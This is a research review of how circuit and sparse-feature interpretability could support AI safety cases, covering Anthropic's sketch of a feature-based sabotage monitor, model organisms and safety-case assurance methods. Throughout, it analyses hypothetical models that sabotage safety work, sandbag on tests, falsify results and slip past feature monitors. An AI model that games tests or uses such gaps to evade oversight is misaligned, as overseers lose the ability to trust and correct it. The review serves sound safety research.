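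A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it closely matches the model. One that scores 2.99 on every prompt where the model scores 3.00 would fail, because the model's score is always higher. The two GPT-2 circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they clearly capture something. Passing is limited evidence too. It means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

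Their results also depended on the ablation method. When they replaced values with those from an altered prompt, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This strange result disappeared when they replaced the values with zeros instead.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues build circuits with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A transcoder reproduces a computation, rather than reconstructing a model's state as an SAE does. It takes the input of an MLP layer, the part of the model that processes each token separately, and predicts the layer's output using sparse features. In a CLT, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

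A replacement model uses the CLT in place of the MLP layers. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were relatively hard prompts, which the original had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the largest CLT had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

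To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms back and reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. But this match isn't evidence for the circuit, because the error terms would guarantee it even if every feature were wrong.

The graph for Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and together the paths produce 95.

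Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for either final digit weakened the whole final-digit path but left the estimate of the sum mostly intact. Suppressing the size features had the opposite effect. These results support the claim that the paths are separate.

The answers fit the circuit less well. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The interventions therefore support the division into paths better than they support a digit-by-digit account of what happens when one path fails.

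Some of the confirmation was also nearly guaranteed, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed, so an intervention on one feature almost had to change the next feature as the direct edge predicts. The effects further along the path and on the final answer are the informative results. But the researchers often had to push features to strongly negative values to change the output, and they typically reported the layer range with the largest effect. This suggests that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

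*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a more demanding test. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model could easily make it stop saying "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it name California's capital. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

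Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got considerably worse over further layers. An edge between nearby features is therefore more reliable than a long chain of edges.

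### How much the graphs cover

Errors also compound along a path. In one graph for the 18-layer model, features and input tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, and error nodes supplied the other 20%. But Ameisen and colleagues could trace only 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, only 0.8² = 64% is traceable after two steps. When the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer, the share they could trace on the same prompt fell to 37%, although error nodes supplied only slightly more of the input (22%).

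The published diagrams are much simpler than these graphs. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain. A safety argument that relies on such a diagram would need that measurement.

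Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves rather than using a fixed test, and they say that even the successes explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked the features.

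The failures are unlikely to be random, and some of the known causes matter for safety:

- **Unusual text.** On a request for malware disguised with erratic spelling and capital letters, almost all nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the graph couldn't show how it had recognised the danger.
- **Attention.** The graphs take attention patterns as given. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature on that option, but not how it had worked out that the option was correct.
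- **Inactive features.** The graphs normally show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that fall silent when it recognises a familiar name, and this silence can be part of the reason why it makes up an answer. If a model deceives because something has suppressed a feature that normally prevents deception, an ordinary graph wouldn't show that feature.

### Would the same circuit turn up again?

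Researchers estimate a circuit from a limited set of prompts, so another set might give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect-object, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. Their circuits, too, consist of large components rather than SAE features.

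They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table shows averages across models and tasks. For the first row, they drew prompts from the original dataset with replacement, which is called bootstrapping.

| What changed | Overlap (Jaccard index) | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
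|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average circuit has an overlap of 0.56, far below that threshold.

Resampling changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues think the general mechanism may be more robust than the individual edges, but a difference between the datasets could also be the cause. The figures for paraphrasing aren't fully comparable with the others, because they leave out subject–verb agreement.

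Many of these circuits also matched the full model poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the indirect-object circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The experiment shows that a common way of finding circuits is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about whether accurate circuits would repeat.

Even an overlap of 0.5 can hide a stable core. Suppose every circuit has 20 edges. Ten are strong and always appear, and the other ten are drawn roughly at random from 30 edges with similar scores near the cut-off. Two such circuits share on average about 13.3 of their 26.7 distinct edges, which gives an index of 0.5 even though half of each circuit is the same every time. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that giving important edges more weight in the measure might reveal such a core. A developer could report how often each edge appears across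 the resampled datasets and rely only on those that nearly always appear.

Feature circuits also vary because their nodes depend on the prompt and the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also tended to be less general in larger dictionaries. Circuits for the same behaviour can therefore have different nodes on different prompts. Grouping features by hand makes such circuits look more alike, but the comparison then depends on the researcher's judgement. However, Marks and colleagues found substantial overlap between their circuits for verb agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase, though these circuits overlapped less with those for simpler sentences.

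The circuit graph also depends on the type of dictionary. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them with features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which may be part of what the model does.

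Retraining the dictionary would test a feature circuit more thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, so ten would take about 2,100. A CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for building attribution graphs on open-weight models, so outside researchers can attempt such tests. They could check whether matching features return and whether the same intervention, such as replacing Texas with California, still changes the answer as expected.

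### When two circuits explain the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data couldn't single out one correct circuit. Instability may be a symptom of non-identifiability, but it can also come from too few prompts or crude estimates.

Two circuits can be equally faithful because one is a backup for the other. If a model can cover up a failed test using either path A or path B, the full model might score 3.0 and the fully ablated one 0.2, while either path alone scores 2.9. Each path then has a faithfulness of 0.96, and a researcher who finds only A may think the circuit is complete. But A alone fails the completeness test because the model still scores 2.9 without it, so a circuit must include both paths to be faithful and complete.

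Two dictionaries can divide the same computation into different features, like the two sets of features for the time of day. Both circuits may be faithful and complete, so checking completeness doesn't help choose between them. The difference hardly matters if their labels give the same explanation. But if the central feature is labeled "hiding a mistake" in one and "pleasing the user" in the other, a safety argument shouldn't rely on either label until further tests of the labels have resolved the disagreement.

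Méloux and colleagues' results include a possible example of two different circuits with nearly equal scores. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of the search gave Greater-Than circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, but they shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). This doesn't prove that the two circuits are equally good explanations, because the measure may be too coarse to tell good circuits from bad ones. Four other settings also gave circuits with an error of about 20%, at sizes from 16 to 23 edges.

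A safety argument can still use evidence that doesn't depend on having the only correct circuit. If replacing the Texas features makes Haiku answer "Sacramento", that result holds however many other circuits fit. A developer can also rely on what all the well-tested circuits share, such as a feature for the failed tests before the model claims success. A circuit that shows a model hiding a mistake is a reason to investigate, even if another circuit gives a more innocent explanation that fits the reply equally well.

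A circuit that shows no deception is much weaker evidence of safety. The model may also produce the same reply through a second path, the cause of any deception may be in the error nodes, or the model may deceive in some other way on other prompts.

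## What would a safety case need from a feature, and what have developers shown?

A circuit explains how a model produces one kind of reply, but a safety case has to cover everything the model might do in a given use. In 2024, Anthropic published a proposal by Roger Grosse for how features could support a safety case. It is one of three hypothetical sketches, not a policy or a plan. All its evidence is invented, on the optimistic assumption that the experiments turn out well, and Grosse doesn't think any of the three sketches fully succeeds. But the proposal is specific enough to show which experiments a developer would have to run.

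### A monitor built from features

Grosse imagines a developer that can't rule out that its model is able to cause a catastrophe or sabotage safety work. The developer claims that the model can't damage the organisation's work or undermine its oversight without triggering a monitor based on features.

To build the monitor, the developer trains dictionaries on all layers and lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model then labels all the features. The developer trusts this model because it triggered none of the tests for sabotage abilities. The developer picks the features whose labels match the concepts, adds features that become active when the monitored model is told or steered to misbehave, and examines the candidates by hand.

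Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may fire in harmless conversations, so the monitor only points them out to the user. Features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should hardly ever fire in such conversations, so the monitor ends the session when one fires. If it ends more than a handful of sessions this way, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

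That last rule allows almost no false alarms. If the developer tolerates five per billion replies, showing that the monitor meets this limit would take about 600 million harmless replies without an alarm. Grosse expects a feature for harmful intent to fire when the model writes about Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, so a few users writing fantasy stories could be enough to shut down the model.

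The developer also promises never to train the model on these features, because the model could learn to keep them inactive while it misbehaves. The developer argues that without such training, nothing encourages the model to suppress the features, and it couldn't plausibly work out how to do so by itself. Researchers could test this second assumption by asking models of different sizes to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping the Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible. If larger models do this better, the assumption will become less safe over time.

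### Validating the features or the pipeline

The main validation uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The imagined developer has three, chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. In all three, features of concern fire every time the model misbehaves but not in harmless situations. Deactivating these features stops the misbehaviour.

Grosse describes two ways to run this test. In the first, the developer learns the features once, on the base model from which the organisms are made, and checks whether they work in each organism. This is convenient, but the features have to keep their meaning through later training. Chopra found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B considerably changed feature activations in a late layer, which suggests that developers shouldn't assume this.

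Alternatively, the developer can repeat the whole pipeline on each organism, from training the dictionary to picking the features, without using information about how the organism was trained. This works even if features change during training. But it tests only the pipeline. The features that will monitor the deployed model come from a new run, and nobody has tested them on an organism.

Suppose the pipeline finds a working set of features in 80% of runs, depending on the seed and on who examines the candidates. It would succeed on all three organisms 51% of the time, but would still fail on one in five deployed models. The developer could discover this failure rate by running the pipeline on each organism with several seeds, which would take correspondingly more work.

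The two versions also differ in what counts as success. The developer reports that features of high concern fired in the pipeline test, but only that "features of concern" fired in the test of fixed features, which could include features of moderate concern. If so, the second test would count as a success even if an organism activated only "deception", although the monitor would let that session continue. This may just be loose wording, but a real safety case should count only alarms that would stop the model.

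The ablation test also lacks the usual controls for general damage. The list of concepts includes social reasoning, and a model without its social-reasoning features may fail at sabotage because it fails at any complicated task involving people.

### From three organisms to every model

Ablation is meant to support the claim that no sabotage can happen without the flagged features. Even a perfect result shows only that sabotage depends on those features in three model organisms, on the tasks the developer tried. Another model might use a combination of features that nobody flagged, a feature that the dictionary lacks, or a process that features don't describe well. The gap between the result and the claim is likely to widen as models become more capable, because they will have more ways to commit sabotage.

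For example, suppose all three organisms falsify test results to get deployed, and a "secret agenda" feature fires each time. The deployed model instead treats a safety test as faulty and quietly corrects the results. The developer gets an equally false report, but the feature doesn't fire because the model represents what it is doing as fixing an error.

Three organisms can establish little, by the same arithmetic as for retraining with new seeds. If they were a random sample of all the ways a model could turn out malign, three successes would show with 95% confidence only that the features catch at least 37% of those ways. Raising this to 80% would take 14 organisms without a failure. Real organisms aren't a random sample, and Grosse warns that misalignment may arise through mechanisms that none of them reproduce.

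Ablation does rule out some coincidences. If the model organisms share a quirk, such as an odd style picked up from their training data, a feature for that quirk may fire whenever they misbehave, but removing that feature wouldn't stop the misbehavior.

A weaker claim would still be valuable. If the monitor caught 80% of sabotage attempts in time for the developer to stop them, it would cut the risk from sabotage by a factor of five. The evidence for this would be more convincing if the model organisms were diverse and the developer had done little searching through their misbehaviour for suitable features, since a feature chosen because it fires on certain examples will do well on them.

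### Rare features, false beliefs and red teams

Three further validations in Anthropic's sketch address other ways in which the monitor could fail.

One problem is that the dictionary may be missing features. To address this, the developer measures how many training examples it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context, such as after a certain phrase. It also measures how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a feature. It then trains the dictionary on enough of the model's pretraining data to learn the features involved in such a backdoor. Grosse reasons that misalignment that arises naturally would take more examples than a deliberately designed backdoor, so the dictionary should cover it as well.

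If a backdoor takes 500 examples and a feature takes 100, a random fifth of the data contains 100 of the backdoor's examples on average, but fewer than 100 almost half the time. A 23% sample contains at least 100 about 95% of the time. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that sample would be 2.3 trillion tokens, 230 times the 10 billion that Gerasimov and colleagues reached with GPT-2. If a feature took 1,000 examples, one pass through all the data wouldn't be enough. Grosse concedes that the numbers may be impractical. The reasoning also covers only misalignment that comes from examples in the pretraining data. If a model learns to cheat during later reinforcement learning, there may be no such examples to count.

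Another validation checks whether a model behaves differently when tested. The developer gives the model the same task twice, introduced once as a test and once as an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Each time, the developer steers "truth" features, which track whether the model treats a statement as true, so that the model accepts the introduction. If the model performs better when it treats the situation as real, it has been hiding abilities.

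Finding no difference is harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks when it expects a test and would solve 70% otherwise. If the steering doesn't convince it that it isn't being tested, it solves 40% with or without steering, just like a model that can only solve 40%. The imagined developer therefore checks when the truth features fire and whether steering them has the expected effect on behaviour, in settings similar to the real tests. It would also help to try the steering on a model organism trained to underperform in tests, since the steering ought to reveal its hidden abilities. Steering may also push the activations so far from normal that the model notices or behaves oddly.

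Finally, a red team trains misaligned models that try to escape detection, and a blue team applies the whole pipeline to them. The red team knows the pipeline but not the specific features, and has to explain how each model could plausibly arise in training. In the sketch, the blue team always wins. In practice, it might lose the first round, improve its methods and win the next five. It would then be unclear whether the methods work in general or only against this red team. That uncertainty matters because, as Grosse acknowledges, the whole argument ultimately relies on this exercise.

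### Does the argument need features to be real?

Grosse doesn't assume that features are real units of the model's reasoning, so cross-seed instability doesn't refute the argument. But he expects the method to work in practice only if a consistent set of directions (or circuits) explains the model's reasoning well, and he doesn't know how far this is true.

He also thinks a feature may be harmful only as part of certain circuits, in which case the monitor would have to track circuits instead. Features may also lose their meaning within a single conversation. After a long text, a model might represent its plans in a way that the dictionary no longer captures. And if the developer has promised users privacy, it can't read the conversation that set off an alarm. Grosse thinks the privacy problem may be tolerable, because the sabotage the monitor addresses mostly concerns the developer's internal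 use of the model.

Supervised probes could replace features in much the same argument. They may be the better choice wherever developers have labelled examples, given how well they did against SAE features in direct comparisons.

### How safety cases grade evidence

Engineers in other industries have methods for judging how much a piece of evidence adds to a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies one of them, Assurance 2.0, to an argument that an AI system can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. Assessors using this method first make a positive case, then look for reasons to doubt it, and finally decide what to do about the doubts that remain.

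In the positive case, what counts is how much the evidence E changes the probability of the claim C, since a claim can be probable without the evidence contributing anything. Two of the measures are

$$\text{Eells} = P(C \mid E) - P(C), \qquad \text{Keynes} = \log\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model isn't sabotaging a project. It then watches a feature that fires in 1% of projects without sabotage, and the feature stays silent. How much this adds depends on how often the feature misses sabotage:

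| Sabotage that the feature misses | Confidence after silence | Eells measure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.047 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.094 |

The developer ends up at least 90% confident in every row, but in the first row none of that confidence comes from the feature. Without knowing the miss rate, the developer can't tell which row applies.

A second piece of evidence adds most when it is diverse, meaning that if the claim were false, the second piece would be unlikely even given the first. If both monitors miss half of all sabotage and their errors are independent, the absence of an alarm from the second raises confidence from 94.7% to 97.2%, whereas a near copy of the first monitor would leave it at 94.7%.

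The reasons for doubt are called defeaters, and there are three types. For the claim that sabotage always triggers the monitor, a rebutting defeater would be an organism that commits sabotage without activating the features. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the harmless test conversations contained no fiction. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference even if the evidence is sound, such as the objection that three organisms can't stand for every possible model.

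Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, even when nobody can settle the question, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or narrow the problem to a minor residual doubt whose risk somebody explicitly assesses and accepts. The possibility of sabotage without any of the flagged features is not minor, so this step in Grosse's argument would fail until the developer found a better answer.

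Small doubts about each part of an argument also add up. In one fragment of the cyberattack argument, seven components all had to be true, and Barrett and colleagues found that each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. If Grosse's four validations all had to hold, independently of each other, and each deserved 90% confidence, the overall confidence would be only 66%. Different lines of evidence for the same claim could raise the overall confidence, because the claim would no longer depend on every one of them being right.

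Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe the method, recommend using these percentages only for comparisons, such as deciding where more work would help most. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of methods that express confidence as a number and only one had a positive view.

### Little experience with mechanistic evidence

Few existing safety cases could serve as templates for using features. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies published by August 2025 and sorts their evidence into seven types. It lists six studies as core references for mechanistic evidence, the fewest of any type, and about 40 for empirical evidence such as tests and red-teaming. The mechanistic type also covers more than SAE features, including the verification of subsystems,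 and a few of the studies aren't about AI.

These numbers show how rarely researchers have used mechanistic evidence in safety cases, not how good that evidence is. Lee and colleagues also found that many studies don't state criteria for the quality of evidence, such as its independence, coverage or reproducibility. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. A developer who wants to cite a feature will therefore find little precedent for how many seeds, near misses or control ablations are enough.

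Another weakness, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, is that most safety cases for advanced AI argue only that a finished model is safe to deploy. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. A safety case should start with development and continue until the system is retired, and somebody has to be responsible for each remaining risk.

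Grosse's rule against training on the features fits this approach well because it applies during development, and testing the finished model alone could not show that the developer had followed it. The monitor needs the same approach after deployment. If fine-tuning can change what a feature detects, the safety case should name the person who retests the feature after each update and has the authority to switch off the model if the feature fails.

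### What tests of behaviour can't establish

Evidence from features is hard to get, but tests of what a model does may not be able to replace it. Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, argue that such tests can't support some of the claims that laws and guidelines now call for. Tests can show that a model has an ability or a bias, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides a dangerous goal whenever it recognises a test gets the same results as a model without that goal.

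A review of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks concluded that the strongest safety claims assume more access to models than independent evaluators normally have. It checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so its classification of any particular law is less certain than its general argument.

Their proposal is a pilot scheme in which an independent evaluator reproduces evidence from inside the model. It asks for three kinds of evidence, none of which requires an SAE:

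| Evidence | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| A linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question | AUROC of 0.95 on new cases of concealment |
| Ablation of the components behind the behaviour | An effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training |

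An outside body sets these minimums before the evaluation, the evaluator works within a fixed compute budget, and the results become public even if the evaluator can't reproduce the developer's findings. These rules would also suit evidence from features, because they make it harder to search for a favourable result or hide an unfavourable one.

The thresholds are less convincing. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee a usable alarm threshold. The comparison before and after training could also reject a sound mechanism. For example, a model may learn to recognise questions about biological weapons during pretraining, and safety training may only connect this knowledge to refusal. A probe for such questions would then work equally well before and after safety training.

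A more basic problem is that the pilot doesn't test the kind of claim that motivates it. Every claim must have the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help with biological weapons, which an evaluator can largely check from behaviour. "The model has no hidden objective" doesn't fit that form unless somebody already has examples of hidden objectives to test against, and a probe that passes on those examples may still miss a different hidden objective. The objection to Grosse's claim about features therefore also applies to claims based on probes.

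Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to fill the gap, so they want a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be more reliable together than any one alone. If evaluators can't reproduce this evidence well enough, Seth and Sankarapu would rather governments demand more modest claims than accept weaker proof.

### What Anthropic argued about Claude Opus 4

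In October 2025, Anthropic released its first attempt at a full argument about sabotage by a deployed model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions is very low but not completely negligible. They call the document a risk report instead of a safety case because it estimates the existing risk and doesn't claim to meet a limit set in advance. At the time, Anthropic knew of no complete argument of this kind from any other leading developer.

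Bowman and colleagues base the conclusion mainly on their moderate confidence that the model has no consistent dangerous goals and that it can't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being noticed. They don't consider this sufficient, so they also examine the most likely routes to harm one by one, taking existing safeguards into account. An internal team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

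Anthropic's published summary doesn't mention features or any other interpretability result. A summary of that length might well omit supporting evidence, but it would be surprising to omit features if the conclusion depended on them. The summary also reports no ablations, error rates or controls for a feature, so nothing in it corresponds to the validations Grosse imagined a year earlier.

The lead author's account is consistent with this. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, mentions interpretability as a possible part of the evidence that a model has no harmful intentions. He also says the exercise revealed an interpretability method that Anthropic hadn't prioritised but that could make part of the argument much stronger, and he describes this as future work.

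Bowman's team originally planned to argue separately that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't want to, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can already do quite a lot of harm. The evidence about their intentions was fairly good, but it couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation makes a model act out of character. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the infrastructure needed to guarantee that they would catch a sabotage attempt.

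The team instead described nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or the model stealing its own weights. It defended a few dozen smaller claims and explained how they combine to keep the risk from each route low. This structure suits features better than Grosse's does. A developer could claim that a certain feature detects, say, 70% of attempts to falsify the results of safety experiments, and test this with realistic examples. It wouldn't have to claim that every possible act of sabotage triggers the monitor. The developer would still have to argue that the nine routes cover the important dangers, but that part of the case doesn't depend on the feature.

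Bowman's team spent most of the six months it needed finding out who would see a warning sign, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would react. The same questions apply to an alarm from a feature. If the feature fires on 90% of sabotage attempts, somebody reads 80% of the alarms in time, and that person recognises 90% of the real cases, the developer stops only 65% of attempts. A feature that never missed would raise this to 72%, whereas reading every alarm in time would raise it to 81%.

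## Which checks does each claim need, and in what order?

Researchers have proposed several sets of checks for features and circuits but haven't agreed on one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that widely accepted standards are lacking and call their own framework a starting point.

Even basic terms such as "specificity" vary in meaning between papers. Templeton and colleagues use it for how reliably the concept is present when a feature fires. Bal, in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, divides the effect on the target by the average effect on everything else. Barez and colleagues divide it by the sum of all effects, including the one on the target. In the earlier invented ablation, deception fell by 40 points while three other behaviours changed by 2, 5 and 1. Specificity is then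 15 by Bal's formula and 0.83 by Barez and colleagues' formula. If the developer measured 20 more behaviours and each changed by 2 points, Bal's score would rise to 19 and the other would fall to 0.45. A pass mark for specificity therefore can't be interpreted without the formula and the list of behaviours measured.

### What the existing proposals cover

Bal's proposal is the most practical one for a single feature. It has four levels of validation:

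| Level | Cost | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Lowest | The feature's direction matches the concept's | Whether the feature ever fires on the concept |
| Firing | Almost none | The feature fires when the concept is present | Whether it also fires on other things |
| Ablation | Moderate | Removing the feature affects this concept more than others | Whether steering works, or whether the result holds on other data |
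| Steering | Moderate | Forcing the feature produces this concept more than others | Whether the feature fires on the concept by itself |

Bal presents these levels as increasing in causal strength, but passing a later level doesn't imply passing an earlier one. For example, the features that never fired on their concept but that Bal could still steer with pass the last level and fail the second. The firing test would have caught all of them with a single run of the encoder, before any intervention.

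Bal also gives four rules for using features in a deployed system:

1. Don't trigger an automatic action from a feature's raw activation or from its silence. Use the feature to decide what needs closer review, in addition to filters on the model's output.
2. Validate the feature for its intended use, because a feature that steers well may detect nothing.
3. Repeat the causal tests after retraining the dictionary.
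4. Tie each version of the SAE to the exact model version and the kind of data on which it passed.

The first rule conflicts with Anthropic's 2024 sketch, in which a high-concern feature ends the session without anyone reviewing the alarm. Bal supports the rule with the 77% figure, which doesn't measure what the abstract claims. A better reason is that deception is rare, so most alarms are false even when the monitor is very accurate. An automatic response can still make sense if it is easy to undo, such as delaying an action until someone reviews it.

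Bal's levels include neither near misses nor a test of whether the feature returns after retraining. The stability filter of Gerasimov and colleagues covers retraining, but a feature can return every time and still have the wrong label. In one version of their abstract, they recommend stability as a filter for faithfulness, while in another they stress that unstable features are "not merely failed or noisy latents". These statements are consistent if developers use the filter only to decide which single features they may cite as units of the model, and not which parts of the activations matter.

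*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting four kinds of results together, from reconstruction to a check against known truth or a practical task. These results are good evidence about a dictionary, but they are mostly averages, so a dictionary could do well on all of them even if its deception feature didn't work.

The broadest proposal is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework that sorts existing tests by the part of a claim they support. Its five kinds of validity concern whether the concept is well defined, whether interventions have the expected effect, whether the effect holds elsewhere, whether the measuring tool is reliable, and whether the label fits the evidence. Its unsigned *Case Study* of SAE features places them as a class in the framework's lowest tiers, from "Proposed" to "Causally suggestive". Some of the case study's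 entries are too pessimistic. For example, it describes agreement between seeds as only partly measured, although Gerasimov and colleagues measured it for every feature in a GPT-2 dictionary.

The most useful requirement in the case study is that researchers state in advance what would prove them wrong. It also includes alternative labels to rule out, such as "formal language combined with negation" or "long sentences".

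Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, stability, causal validity, and usefulness to people. The other proposals mostly leave out usefulness to people. Researchers measure it by checking whether people who have seen an explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who haven't. This would be a good test for a circuit diagram in a safety case, because reviewers have to draw conclusions from the diagram.

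Barez and colleagues think strong methods should do well on all five dimensions. That standard is reasonable for judging a method, but too strict for many claims about a feature, such as the claim that it detects deception.

### Checks for each claim

The table shows which checks each of the four claims needs.

| Claim | Fires on new positives | Quiet on near misses | Returns after retraining | Ablation | Steering | Comparison with simpler methods | Blind test on model organisms |
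|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It detects deception | Required | Required | Useful | Beside the point | Beside the point | Useful | Useful |
| Its silence means no deception | Required | Useful | Useful | Useful | Beside the point | Useful | Required |
| It steers the model | Beside the point | Beside the point | Beside the point | Useful | Required | Useful | Useful |
| It is part of a circuit | Required | Required | Required | Required | Useful | Beside the point | Useful |

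A circuit claim also needs tests of faithfulness and completeness, and every claim needs new tests when the model or the dictionary changes.

Some of these marks are open to dispute. Bal treats ablation as the test for monitoring, but the table marks it as irrelevant to detection because a detector doesn't have to cause what it detects. In Bal's second run, the features that failed at monitoring did so because they never fired, so ablating them added no information about detection.

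Ablation can reveal a problem with the claim that a silent feature means the model isn't deceiving. If the model deceives just as often without the feature, deception evidently doesn't depend on it, and the feature may well be silent during some deception. If deception drops after ablation, that doesn't prove the feature fires whenever the model deceives, for the same reasons that undermine this step in Anthropic's sketch. Near misses are of limited use for this claim because false alarms don't make silence less reliable. But if the feature fires on every reply, it is never silent and the claim is empty.

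Claims that rely on a feature's silence require blind tests on model organisms, because developers can only write examples of the kinds of deception they have thought of. Even a very low miss rate on those examples is weak evidence that the feature would detect other kinds.

A feature doesn't have to fire on a concept to be useful for steering. Arad and colleagues got good results with features that promote a word without firing on it. The feature also doesn't need to reappear when the SAE is retrained, as long as the developer keeps using the same direction and has measured its effect. A general claim that SAE features steer well would need tests on SAEs trained with several seeds.

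A feature can detect deception even if a probe detects it better, so the claim that the feature detects deception doesn't require a comparison with a probe. The comparison matters when deciding whether to use the feature. Barez and colleagues say that supervised methods may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

Ablation is required for circuits, although a backup in the model can make a genuine part of a circuit fail the test.

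### Must a monitor's feature be stable across seeds?

Mechanistic Validity makes the strongest argument for requiring stability. It argues that if an instrument doesn't give the same result twice, the result can't be valid, however convincing a single run looks. Low agreement between seeds therefore limits the validity of everything else. This is correct if the instrument is the whole procedure, from training the dictionary to labelling the feature. A developer who claims to have a method for finding a model's deception feature has to show that rerunning the method finds the same feature.

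A monitor uses one finished feature. As long as the dictionary and the model stay fixed, that feature gives the same reading for the same text, apart from rounding. It may detect deception accurately even if the method that produced it is unreliable. Developers can test this directly by checking whether high readings go with deception in held-out data.

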